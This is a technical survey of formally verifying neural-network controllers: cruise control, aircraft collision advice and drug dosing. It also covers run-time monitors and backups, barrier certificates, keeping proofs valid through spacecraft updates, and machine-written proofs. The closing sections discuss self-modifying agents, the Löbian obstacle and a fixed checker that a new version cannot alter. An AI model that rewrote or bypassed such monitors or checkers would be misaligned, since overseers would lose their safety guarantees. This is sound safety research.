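| Gap | Accelerate at 2 m/s² | Keep the same speed | Brake at 3 m/s² | Brake fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| 42.5 m | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| 41 m | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
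| 40 m | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |

A controller that always braked fully would be safe but useless. Within the envelope, a network can learn which actions save energy or give passengers a smoother ride.

To compare a network with the envelope, engineers need a condition that relates the state before a decision to the action chosen. The ModelPlex method derives this condition, the *monitor formula*, from the envelope. For cruise control, the formula is little more than the three options joined by "or". Larger envelopes have many branches and intermediate calculations, so someone writing the formula by hand could easily make a mistake. ModelPlex derives it by logical proof, so whenever the formula is true, the envelope permits the action.

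### Checking the network before use

VerSAILLE, the method of Teuber and colleagues, requires one proof about the network: in every state that satisfies the invariant, the network's action satisfies the monitor formula. The guarantee for unlimited time then follows by induction:

1. The car starts in a state that satisfies the invariant.
2. The network's action satisfies the monitor formula, so the envelope permits it.
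3. By the envelope's proof, no permitted action leads to a collision before the next decision, and the invariant still holds at that decision.
4. The same argument then applies to the next decision, and to every later one.

The network check must cover every state in the invariant, but only one decision in each. It doesn't compute reachable sets, so it avoids the growing over-estimates that limit closed-loop tools to time horizons of seconds. If engineers retrain the network, they have to repeat only this check, because the envelope and monitor formula stay the same.

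The formulas contain squares such as v², but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so the researchers' tool replaces each curved boundary with straight pieces. For example, for closing speeds up to 100, d ≥ v²/(2B) is certain to hold if d is at least 50²/(2B) when v is at most 50, and at least 100²/(2B) when v is higher. This approximation can produce false alarms, which the tool removes by checking the exact condition. Within a small enough region, a ReLU network is a linear formula, so the tool substitutes that formula for the network in the check. In principle, the tool either proves the requirement or finds every region where the network breaks it.

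They tried this on cruise-control networks with 128 and 256 ReLU units, and each analysis took between 47 seconds and 5 minutes. The larger network produced an unsafe action for about 3 per cent of its inputs, and some of these actions led to a crash in simulation. The researchers retrained it twice, starting about 13 per cent of the practice runs in the regions the tool had found. The new network was safe except at gaps below 0.08 and low speeds, where an emergency brake could take over. By comparison, the only closed-loop tool to prove anything about this problem took 711 seconds to show that driving would stay safe for 0.1 seconds, and only for 0.009 per cent of the states.

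The guarantee has no time limit, but the researchers checked only gaps from 0 to 100 and relative speeds from −200 to 200, and the proof does not cover any trip that leaves these ranges. A car that falls further behind is in no immediate danger, but its return to the checked range needs a separate argument.

In another of their tests, they trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind, and it flew 30,000 simulated time steps without a crash. The verifier then found that the network could choose unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The simulation had missed this because only particular sequences of gusts would lead to trouble, and random wind almost never produced them. Such sequences would be far more likely to occur during a mission of several years.

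### Collision advice for aircraft

The most demanding test was on networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Each has 270 ReLU units in six layers and chooses one of nine advisories, such as "do not climb" or "descend at least 1,500 feet per minute". Other researchers had already proved an envelope for this task in differential dynamic logic (dL), so Teuber and colleagues only had to check the networks against it.

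They considered an intruder in level flight, at most 8,000 feet above or below and between 6 and 40 seconds from a near collision. The result depended on which advisory the pilot had received before:

| Previous advisory | Result | Regions with unsafe advice | Time for full analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | None | 0.35 hours |
| Do not descend | Safe | None | 0.28 hours |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 hours |
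| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 hours |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 hours |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 hours |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 hours |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 hours |

In one of the unsafe cases, the pilot is climbing on the network's advice when the advice changes to descend. An avoidable near collision follows six seconds later.

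In the two cases found safe, a less complete analysis also found unsafe advice when the intruder climbs or descends. The researchers also left the advisory "clear of conflict" out of the check, as earlier work on the envelope had done. A network that always reported "clear of conflict" would therefore pass, even though a missing warning can be as dangerous as a wrong one.

Even so, the result is impressive for a network of this size. The researchers say that earlier work on properties covering a network's full range of inputs had reached about 100 ReLU units, and that comparable work with no time limit had reached about 30. Much of the improvement comes from how their tool divides the problem. For one of the previous advisories, expanding the logical formula could produce up to 39 trillion cases, but the tool needed about 19,000.

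### A drug-delivery controller

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar division to a medical device. The antibiotic vancomycin can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood is too high and fail to cure the infection if it is too low. Every 12 hours, a network chooses a dose based on the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The limit is that the concentration never exceeds a safe maximum.

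In their model, a dose D adds the following amount to the concentration t hours later:

C(D, t) = (D/V) × ka/(ka − ke) × (e^(−ke·t) − e^(−ka·t))

Here ka and ke are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and V is the volume through which it spreads. The added amount rises to a peak after ln(ka/ke)/(ka − ke) hours and then falls. The only condition on the network is that the present concentration plus the peak of the new dose must not exceed the maximum.

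If doses are far enough apart for each to peak before the next, the drug left from earlier doses is already declining at each dosing decision. The total concentration therefore never exceeds the concentration at that moment plus the new dose's peak. The researchers proved this in the theorem prover Rocq by induction on the number of doses, so the result covers treatment of any length. For a given patient, the peak is the dose multiplied by a fixed number, so the condition on the network is linear. An existing verifier, Marabou, could check it for a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units.

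Suppose ka is 1 per hour, ke is 0.1 per hour and V is 50 litres. A dose then peaks after about 2.6 hours, and each 100 milligrams adds at most 1.55 milligrams per litre. If the maximum is 30 milligrams per litre and the patient is at 18, the network may give no more than about 775 milligrams.

Kidney function can change during treatment, partly because of the drug itself. If ke falls to 0.05, the same dose peaks at 13.2 instead of 12, and the bound rises to 31.2, above the maximum. The actual concentration would reach only about 29, because the bound ignores the earlier drug that the body removes in the meantime. But the proof does not apply again until someone updates the patient's figures and repeats the network check.

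The model also simplifies the treatment by describing a swallowed dose. For severe infections, doctors normally give vancomycin into a vein because the gut absorbs little of it. In the theorem, drug already in the blood at the start affects the first dose but is not counted in the total that must stay below the maximum. This omission looks easy to fix, since the amount of that drug only declines. The network check covers temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C and weights from 50 to 100 kilograms, so it does not cover a patient with a fever of 40.5 °C.

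Sirman and colleagues mention two further limits. The Rocq proof assumes Marabou's answer is correct instead of checking a proof of it, so an error in Marabou could make the whole result false. They also did not evaluate how well the network treats patients. A controller that treated patients well would satisfy the safety condition, but so would one that gave everyone almost nothing.

### Enforcing the envelope in operation

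Many networks are far too large for this kind of check. A run-time monitor can still compare each action with the envelope before the action takes effect, however large the network is.

In the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a system has a complex main controller and a simple backup that engineers can prove safe. A decision program normally lets the main controller run but switches to the backup when the next action could make recovery impossible. A *shield* usually intervenes less, replacing a forbidden action with a permitted one and leaving the network in control.

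A *barrier-function filter* makes the smallest change to a network's output that satisfies a control barrier function's inequality. For example, the docking craft from the section on physical motion had to brake at 0.005 m/s² or more when it was 100 metres away and closing at 1 m/s. The filter would leave an output of 0.01 m/s² unchanged but raise 0.002 to 0.005.

A proof of any such arrangement must show that the backup action keeps the system safe from every state in the invariant, and that the monitor accepts an action only if the invariant will still hold when the backup could next take over. Checking that the present state is safe is not enough. Suppose the docking craft can brake at 0.015 m/s² and decides every 10 seconds. At 100 metres from the port and 1.73 m/s, it can only just stop in time. If the monitor lets it coast because it is still safe at that moment, it travels another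 17 metres before the next decision, and then hits the port at 0.72 m/s even under full braking.

The monitor must also allow for the time needed to switch to the backup computer. If the backup takes 5 seconds to start, the monitor must allow for 15 seconds of coasting instead of 10, which lowers the highest safe speed at 100 metres from 1.59 to 1.52 m/s. On a long mission, the backup may sit unused for years, so engineers need to test it regularly to know that it will still start in 5 seconds.

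The program that guards the probe's transmitter does the same for discrete commands. If a neural planner repeatedly issues transmit commands when the battery is too low, the program will block each one, and the probe will stay safe but send no data.

Wrong measurements are more dangerous. If the docking craft's range finder overstates the distance by 5 metres, the monitor lets the craft begin its emergency stop 5 metres too late, and the craft hits the port at about 0.39 m/s. A second computer doesn't help if it uses the same range finder. Engineers can subtract the largest expected error from every reading, but they have to know how large that error will be in the last year of the mission.

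The model of the physical motion may also be wrong. ModelPlex can derive a second monitor that checks whether the model allows the change between two observed states. If the model assumes braking of at least 0.02 m/s², ten seconds of full braking should reduce the speed by at least 0.2 m/s. Worn thrusters that provide only 0.015 m/s² reduce it by 0.15 m/s, and the monitor can report the difference.

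Such a monitor has to tolerate some measurement error. If each speed reading can be wrong by 0.03 m/s, the difference between two readings can be wrong by 0.06 m/s, and the monitor may miss a shortfall of 0.05 m/s. It also detects a problem only after the motion has departed from the model. If a craft first brakes hard when it has no distance to spare, the monitor will detect weak thrusters too late for the craft to stop. Test firings far from the port would reveal the weakness while there is still room to slow down.

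### Training a network to be the barrier function

All these methods need an envelope or a barrier function, which can be hard to find. Some researchers therefore train a neural network to be the barrier function, much as one team did to prove that a docking craft would arrive and obey a speed limit. They retrain the network on any counterexamples that a solver finds. Once the solver proves that none exist, the barrier function is valid regardless of how it was trained.

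For continuous motion, the conditions involve the network's slope as well as its value, because h' depends on how steeply h changes in the direction of motion. General solvers that work with the exact formulas become very slow as the network or the number of state variables grows. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025), Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues instead divide the states into small regions and calculate linear upper and lower bounds on the value and slope in each one. If the condition holds for the least favourable bounds in every region, it holds for the network.

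The condition multiplies the slope by the speed of motion, and a product of two varying quantities is not linear. The method replaces the product with a linear bound called a *McCormick relaxation*. For example, if x is between 1 and 2 and y is between 3 and 5, then xy is always at least 3x + y − 3. The error is largest at x = 2 and y = 5, where this bound gives 8 and the true product is 10. Halving both ranges reduces the largest error from 2 to 0.5. The method therefore splits a region whenever its bounds are too loose to show whether the condition holds.

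Vertovec and colleagues report that this lets them verify larger networks than solvers that use the exact formulas. The number of regions can still grow quickly with the number of state variables, since halving every range in six dimensions turns one box into 64. A successful check proves only that some safe action exists in every state of the region, so a filter or another controller still has to choose that action during operation.

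### Certificates when the equations are unknown

The solver normally needs the equations of motion. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs them from a recording of a single run. The method starts with a list of all the terms the equations might contain, such as x or sin²(x), and calculates how much each term contributes. In one example with two state variables and six possible terms, a run of length seven is enough. The reconstruction is exact only if the list is complete and the measurements contain no noise, and real sensors always have some noise.

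They also relax the conditions on the certificate by looking k steps ahead, as k-induction does for software. The certificate's value B must be at most 0 in the starting states and greater than (k − 1)ε in the unsafe ones. B may rise by up to ε in a single step, but after any k steps it must be no higher than it was before them. B therefore never exceeds (k − 1)ε, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

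In the example with six terms, k is 2, ε is 0.1, and the certificate is a network with four hidden units. The solver rejected the first candidate, so the researchers added 20 points near the counterexample and retrained the network. The second candidate passed. Looking ahead helped, because this candidate would have failed the ordinary one-step test. A simpler example, with two hidden units and k = 3, succeeded on the seventh attempt.

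These are small demonstrations, and the guarantee in the first example has a gap. The solver checked only states in which both variables are between −2 and 2, and the method assumes that the system never leaves this square. But under the example's own equations, a run from the permitted starting point (1.5, −1) leaves the square after 11 steps. The run is harmless because it then keeps moving away from the unsafe region, but the certificate does not prove that.

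It is possible to certify much larger systems if they have the right structure. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) study *monotone* systems, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. Road traffic can behave this way, because more cars now mean at least as many cars later. They also require that if a state is unsafe, every state with equal or higher values is unsafe too, as with a limit on traffic density.

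They prove that if such a system is safe, it always has a certificate that is itself monotone. This makes checking much easier. Suppose the states are divided into boxes. The highest corner of a box leads to the highest possible next state, and the certificate has its highest value there, so one simulation from that corner covers every state in the box. The method needs no solver and no equations, only a simulator and the knowledge that the system is monotone. These are some of the results:

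| System | State variables | Simulator queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 2,000 | 2,301 | 62 seconds |
| Motorway traffic | 1,000 | 151,001 | 9 minutes |
| Oscillators linked like a power grid | 13,659 | 13,666 | 13 minutes |
| Ribosome model | 1,000 | 16,001 | 3.9 hours |

Two other methods that they tried on population models failed to finish within 12 hours with only three state variables.

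However, monotone systems are easier than their size suggests. In the traffic problem, each section of road starts with a density of at most 5 and must stay within 40. Every possible trajectory stays at or below the one that starts at 5 everywhere and always has the largest inflow. Simulating that trajectory shows whether the limit holds for as long as the simulation runs. If no density rises during some step, none will rise afterwards, so a limit that has held until then will hold permanently. We can therefore infer little from a result for 13,659 variables about a ten-variable system that is not monotone.

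The docking craft is one such system. If it brakes harder when closer to the port, starting closer can lead to a lower speed at the next step. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but the larger system usually overestimates the motion, so a proof may fail even though the original system is safe.

The method can also need too many boxes. In a traffic example with two state variables, four boxes were too coarse for a one-step certificate, which needed 103,000. Looking further ahead reduces the number of boxes, and the proof for 1,000 sections of road looked ahead 50,000 steps.

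### Choosing between the approaches

All the approaches assume that the physical model and the sensors are accurate enough. They differ in what else has to remain true during the mission:

| Approach | What the proof covers | What must remain true |
|---|---|---|
| Check the controlling network in advance | Every action it can choose in the checked states | The network on board gives the same outputs as the verified one, and the state stays in the checked ranges |
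| Enforce the envelope in operation | The monitor and backup, with any network | Both keep working, respond in time, and cannot be bypassed |
| Use a network as the barrier function | The region in which the system can stay safe | A controller or filter always chooses an action that satisfies the condition |

Checking a network in advance needs no extra hardware, and nothing takes control away from the network at an awkward moment. But it relies on a complicated verifier, and the 2026 competition showed that such tools still make mistakes. It also relies on every weight staying the same. One of the collision-avoidance networks has about 11,000 weights. If each bit has a one in 100 million chance of flipping on a given day, as in the earlier example, unprotected memory holding those weights would have about 13 flips in ten years, so the network on board would no longer be the one that was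 verified.

A run-time monitor can catch a dangerous action whether poor training or a damaged weight caused it. The monitor's own memory needs protection, but it is much smaller than the network's. For a spacecraft that has to run a large network for years, enforcement is probably the better choice if a safe backup action exists. Without one, a monitor can detect a mistake but cannot correct it.

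Engineers can also combine the approaches. The retrained cruise-control network was safe everywhere in the checked range except at very small gaps, so a monitor would have to intervene only at those gaps. Limiting intervention this way removes most of the risk that the backup will interrupt the mission, and engineers can test the backup in a small, known set of states.

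## Keeping a proof valid when the system is changed during the mission

Each proof so far covers one fixed version of a system, but few systems stay the same for years. Engineers correct errors, adjust settings for worn parts and retrain networks on new data. Any of these changes can break a condition the old proof relied on.

### The loss of Mars Global Surveyor

NASA lost contact with its Mars Global Surveyor in November 2006, after the spacecraft had studied Mars for four times as long as planned, according to NASA's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss*. An internal review board traced the loss to an update five months earlier. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007) gives the board's preliminary account.

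The spacecraft had two redundant control systems. Each stored the direction in which to point the main antenna in an emergency, and the two copies should have been identical. In September 2005, controllers updated the copies at different times and entered the direction with slightly different precision. The difference was too small to matter, but a later memory readout revealed it. In June 2006, the team tried to make the copies match but specified the wrong memory addresses. The new data disabled the limits on how far the solar arrays could turn and corrupted the emergency antenna direction.

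The error had no visible effect until 2 November, when a routine command drove one array against its mechanical stop. The fault-protection software classified the array as stuck and put the spacecraft into an emergency orientation that exposed one battery to the Sun. The battery overheated. The power software misclassified this as overcharging and stopped charging the battery early, and the other battery could not support the full load. Both were probably empty within 12 hours. The antenna was pointing away from Earth, so controllers could not see what was happening.

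The update broke two conditions. The stored array limits no longer matched what the hardware could do, and the stored emergency direction no longer pointed the antenna at Earth. These conditions resemble "test mode is off" in the battery example, which is true because no instruction on board changes it. A direct write from the ground is not an instruction in the program, so a proof about the flight software alone would have treated this change as impossible.

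The board found that the team had followed its procedures, but that the procedures were inadequate to catch the errors. It said the team should have periodically reviewed whether the control settings still suited the spacecraft. NASA had reduced staff and budgets during the extended mission. The board thought such cuts can increase risk, but it found no direct evidence that these cuts caused the loss.

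### Starting a new version in an old state

An update usually keeps the system's current state, so the new version may not begin in one of the starting states its proof assumes. Suppose the battery on the probe with the 20 per cent limit is ageing and will soon lose up to 3 points a step instead of 2. Engineers send a patch that raises the arming threshold from 24 to 26. The new invariant is "transmitter on implies b ≥ 20, and armed on implies b ≥ 23".

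When the patch takes effect, armed may be on with the charge at 22, which the old invariant allows. If the next step removes 3 points, the transmitter comes on at 19. Each version has a valid proof for its own conditions, but the switch between them breaks the limit.

The patch can avoid this by turning both switches off as it takes effect. More generally, engineers have to prove that every state the old version may leave behind satisfies the new invariant after any conversion by the patch. They also have to consider the time when only part of the update is in place, as when only one of Mars Global Surveyor's control systems had the new antenna direction.

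### Checking only what changed

If a changed component still meets its old contract, every proof that used the contract remains valid, so engineers need to check only that component. *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, from the blockchain software company Category Labs, describes a proof divided in a similar way. The company first proved a property of a mathematical model of some balance checks, then proved that the actual C++ function is equivalent to the model. If programmers rewrite the function to make it faster, they should have to redo only the second proof.

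When a contract itself changes, engineers need to know which proofs relied on it. *Learning to Formulate* (2026) describes a way to track this in automated hardware and software design, where the design changes at every step. The method links each statement to the statements that its proof uses. After a change, the changed statements and everything that depends on them, directly or indirectly, need rechecking. The remaining proofs stay valid if the links are complete and never form a loop. If 12 of a spacecraft's 200 proved statements depend on the battery's largest drain, changing that value means rechecking those 12.

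It is hard to identify every part of the system that a proof depends on. In Mars Global Surveyor's design, the solar-array limits presumably did not depend on the antenna direction. But if a command can write to any address, every stored value depends on that command being correct. Memory protection that confines each update to its own component would remove most of these hidden dependencies.

Changes that only add restrictions are easier to handle. For example, if a new planner for the docking craft brakes fully in more states than the envelope requires, the old proof still covers it.

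### Reusing the proof of a neural network

Limiting the effects of retraining a network is harder. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) points out that a program edit usually affects a small part of a large program, whereas most network updates change weights in one or many layers. The paper's tool, IVAN, therefore reuses the way the old proof divided the problem into cases.

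Verifiers split undecided ReLU units into cases only when a first attempt fails. In the IVAN paper's small example, the original proof took nine attempts. Four failed and led to splits, and the other five succeeded. For the updated network, IVAN can start from the five successful cases and skip the four failures. It also removes splits that helped little, which leaves three cases to check.

IVAN still checks every case on the new network. If the old division doesn't suit the new network well, the proof takes longer but is just as reliable. The researchers also show that if the weights change by less than a certain amount, the old division works unchanged.

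On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. The best case was 43 times as fast. At 3.8 times the speed, a check that took a month would take about eight days. That would help a team preparing an update, but would not make it practical to verify a network if doing so was far from feasible before.

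Another method stores an intermediate result. Suppose a verifier has proved that a network's final answer is correct whenever the outputs of its second layer lie in a certain box. On a new problem, the verifier can stop after two layers if all the possible outputs of the second layer fit inside that box. Earlier researchers used this method to speed up related checks on one network, or on a copy with less precise weights.

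Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, found that this method can also slow verification down. They estimate the speedup for a network with L layers as

1 / (1 + c − ρ(L − k)/L),

where the box comes after layer k, ρ is the share of problems that fit inside a box, and c is the extra time for building and searching the boxes, as a share of the normal verification time. Take seven layers, a box after the second, and c = 0.1. If 60 per cent of problems fit, verification is about 1.5 times as fast, but if only 10 per cent fit, it is about 3 per cent slower.

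A wide box fits more problems but leaves more ReLU units undecided, so the verifier may be unable to prove anything about the box. Das and colleagues built a tool that predicts when boxes are worth using. On average, it was 1.13 times as fast as an earlier method that also used boxes.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses results across different verification queries on the same network. Once the verifier has ruled out a violation in some combination of cases, that combination stays ruled out for any smaller set of inputs. But a long mission often needs a larger set, for example to allow for drifting sensors, and retraining the network can introduce a violation where there was none.

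### Sending the proof with the code

In the methods above, engineers check the proof on the ground and the spacecraft accepts whatever they send. George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) has the receiver check the proof instead:

1. The receiver's designers fix a safety policy, such as "never write outside this region of memory".
2. The sender writes a program and finds a proof that it obeys the policy.
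3. The receiver works out, from the program it received, exactly what needs proving, and checks that the proof establishes it.
4. The receiver runs the program only if the check succeeds.

The receiver doesn't need to trust the sender. *BlockCert* (2025) makes this point when applying a similar idea to parts of language models. If radio noise alters the program in transit, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy.

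The method is practical because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. For example, discovering that 8,051 is not prime may take a while, but anyone told that it equals 83 × 97 can confirm this with one multiplication.

*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) uses the same approach for neural networks. A solver that nobody has to trust looks for a certificate showing that no input in a given case violates the limit. Suppose a violation would require x + y ≤ 4, x ≥ 3 and y ≥ 2. Adding the last two conditions gives x + y ≥ 5, which contradicts the first. A certificate lists the number by which to multiply each condition before adding them. The checker only has to do the arithmetic, and it uses exact fractions, so rounding cannot affect the result. With d variables, a certificate needs at most d + 1 conditions. However, a proof that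 splits the network into thousands of cases may need thousands of certificates.

The update that led to the loss of Mars Global Surveyor changed stored numbers, so checking it would have been even simpler. A small program could have rejected any write that left the array limits outside the hardware's range or pointed the emergency antenna away from Earth. This would have required someone to put those conditions in the policy and every write to go through the checker.

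### Learning in operation

A system that learns during the mission may change its weights every few seconds, too often for anyone to verify each version. These changes don't require new proofs if a fixed monitor keeps every action within an envelope already proved safe and the learning program can't write to the monitor's memory.

The situation is different if the system learns a number that the envelope uses, such as the docking craft's maximum braking B. Overestimating B is dangerous, so a cautious design might let the software lower B automatically but raise it only with approval from the ground. However, the software can still lower B too late. Suppose the craft is 100 metres from the port and closing at 1.7 m/s. With B = 0.015 m/s², its stopping distance is about 96 metres. If the software then learns that B is really 0.014 m/s², the stopping distance is about 103 metres. The craft cannot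 stop in time, so its current state does not satisfy the new invariant. Test firings far from the port would avoid this.

### Proofs written by machines

Until recently, redoing a proof about software after every patch was rarely practical. Proofs that Anthropic and Theorem reported in October 2026 suggest that this is changing. They cover 239 entry points, the places where automatic tests feed in data, in 123 libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check written into the program).

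RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that Claude turned existing tests into formal specifications and wrote proofs, which the theorem prover Rocq checked. The work uncovered errors that ordinary testing had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Claude also corrected errors and wrote new proofs for the corrected programs, as a mission requires after a patch.

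The proofs apply to single-threaded programs for the RISC-V family of processors, running in a model of Linux. Each program must be statically linked, meaning it includes all the library code it uses. Anthropic says the guarantees cover only the properties, inputs and assumptions stated in each proof, so verified software can still have other errors.

These limits matter for spacecraft. The Curiosity rover runs 120 tasks in parallel, and the deadlock on Deep Space 1 depended on the timing of two processes. A proof for single-threaded code cannot cover that kind of timing. The main loop of flight software also never exits, so "exits normally" could describe at most one pass through the loop.

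In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported proving a more ambitious property of a single piece of software, the library that implements Signal's encrypted messaging. Its system, AlphaProof Code, proved, for example, that messages stay protected before and after someone temporarily gains access to a device. The work took four weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). As a test, the researchers put two old errors back into the code, and the system proved that each faulty version was insecure.

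The proof of Signal's encryption protocol does not cover the whole app, although Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* calls it complete. It also relies on assumptions about the low-level cryptographic routines, as Libnanews' *Signal* explains. The proof has about 6.5 million lines and rests on about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that people have to trust. The team had a head start because the Signal Foundation had already verified smaller parts of the code.

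According to Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026), specialists used to spend a lot of time both describing the properties and proving them, and AI agents mainly reduce the time spent on proving. Google would not say what the project cost. RBC-Ukraine reports that Anthropic expects better models and the reuse of proofs to make verification much cheaper.

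Metz notes in a New York Times article that someone still has to specify what the software should do. DeepMind's experts reviewed every specification. In Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*, DeepMind researcher Swarat Chaudhuri compares letting AI write both the goals and the proofs to letting it take exams it has set for itself.

Models can at least help to write specifications. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) report in *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* that Claude produced "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8 per cent of the problems in a benchmark. But these problems are short exercises that already come with a description of the right behaviour. Raising the battery limit from 20 to 30 per cent as the battery ages is harder, because someone first has to notice that the old limit no longer protects the probe.

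Machine-written proofs can also be too long to send to a spacecraft. The total in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) is for the 123 libraries, an average of about 1.5 million lines each. At 40 characters a line, one library's proof would be about 60 MB and take more than five days to send at 1,000 bits per second. Engineers would probably check such proofs on the ground and send only the program, so the spacecraft would again depend on the ground check.

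### When the system can rewrite its own checker

Proof-carrying code relies on a fixed checker. Some theorists have asked what happens if a machine is allowed to rewrite all of its software, including the part that checks changes.

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a design for a machine that can rewrite its own software. One part of the software acts while another searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its initial software, what it knows of its environment, and how it earns reward. The machine rewrites itself once it has proved that doing so now has a higher expected reward than continuing the search. A rewrite can replace any part of this software, including the proof search. Schmidhuber accepted that the machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove to be worthwhile.

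A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 suggests that these may include some very natural improvements. Let T be a theory that can express ordinary arithmetic and reason about its own proofs, and write □P for "T proves P". Löb's theorem is:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The formula □P → P means that if P is provable, it is true. The theorem shows that T can prove this formula only for statements P that it also proves. For example, if T proved the formula when P is "0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent theory of this strength therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true.

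The proof uses a statement S that refers to itself. Kurt Gödel showed how to construct an S that T proves equivalent to □S → P, or "if T proves this statement, then P".

1. Suppose T proves S. Then T proves □S → P, which is equivalent to S. T also proves □S, because it can confirm its own proofs. Together these give P, so T proves P.
2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself, so T proves □S → □P.
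3. We assumed that T proves □P → P. Combining this with step 2, T proves □S → P.
4. That is equivalent to S, so T proves S, and therefore also □S.
5. From steps 3 and 4, T proves P.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to self-modifying agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose an agent takes an action only when T proves that the action is safe. It considers replacing itself with a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T, but is better at planning. The agent can't list the successor's future actions, because to predict them it would have to plan as well as the successor does.

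The agent can prove that the successor takes an action only if T proves it safe. To approve the successor, the agent must also infer that an action is safe from the fact that T proves it safe (□P → P). By Löb's theorem, it can make this inference only for actions it can already prove safe. It therefore has to reject a successor that uses the same standard of proof. A Gödel machine faces the same obstacle if it tries to justify a rewrite with proofs that the new version has yet to find.

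Simply letting each version trust the next one's proofs can also go wrong. Suppose a machine must eventually press a button. Each version reasons that the next will act only if it has proved that the button eventually gets pressed, so each leaves the job to the next and no version ever presses it. Yudkowsky called this the *procrastination paradox*. It concerns a liveness requirement, and a deadline prevents the endless delay because some version will have no time left to pass on the task.

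### A limited number of updates

The obstacle disappears if the number of updates has a known maximum. Let S₀ be ordinary arithmetic. Let S₁ be S₀ plus axioms that everything S₀ proves is true, let S₂ add the same for S₁, and so on. An agent that uses S₁ can approve a successor that uses S₀, because the missing step is an axiom of S₁.

For a ten-year mission with an update every month, the first version uses S₁₂₀, the next uses S₁₁₉, and the version after the 120th update uses S₀. Each version only has to approve a theory weaker than its own. Choosing a successor is also an action that needs a safety proof, so the guarantee covers the whole chain. If the axioms of ordinary arithmetic are true, all the added axioms are true too.

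The maximum number of updates can be enormous, because describing S_N takes little more space than writing down N. With N = 2^64, a machine could update itself a thousand times a second for about 585 million years. A finite chain of ever weaker theories therefore avoids the obstacle for any real mission, provided S₀ is strong enough for the safety proofs.

The first machine can't justify going back to its previous version if the latest one turns out to be faulty. After 70 updates, for example, it uses S₅₀, while the previous version used S₅₁. Spacecraft commonly keep an older version of their software for such emergencies, so returning to it would need approval from outside the chain.

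Benja Fallenstein proposed another answer that avoids choosing the maximum in advance. It adds a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. An agent that has a proof of a claim about κ may conclude that the claim holds for κ − 1. All versions can then use the same theory. In 2013, Paul Christiano and co-authors instead replaced certain truth with probability. They showed that a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, accurate to within any margin, however small. Their argument proves that such probabilities exist but doesn't give a practical way to calculate them.

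### A checker that never changes

A fixed checker allows any number of updates without a chain of theories. Suppose the checker installs a new version only if given a proof in T that the version will keep every action within the envelope and cannot alter the checker. That the running version has such a proof is then an inductive invariant over updates. If everything T proves is true, the safety limit holds after every update.

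This still assumes that T proves only true statements. Engineers make that assumption once, before launch, just as they assume that the processor works, and no version on board has to prove it. A new version's proof covers only what that version does before the next update, because the fixed checker then decides what replaces it.

The checker must also be correct, but it can be small, and other checkers can confirm its answers. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the groups behind the theorem prover Lean ran several independent checkers on a proof of 17 million lines. Two of the checkers came with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Löb's theorem limits this guarantee. A theory can prove that a checker follows the theory's rules exactly, but if the theory is consistent, only a stronger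 theory can prove that those rules never lead to a false statement.

A fixed checker also keeps any mistakes in its policy. If the battery limit needs to be raised from 20 to 30 per cent, the checker will still accept patches that respect only the old limit. Engineers on the ground can replace the checker only if they keep a way to write to its memory. Writing to the wrong address could then disable the checker, as happened to the limits on Mars Global Surveyor's solar arrays.
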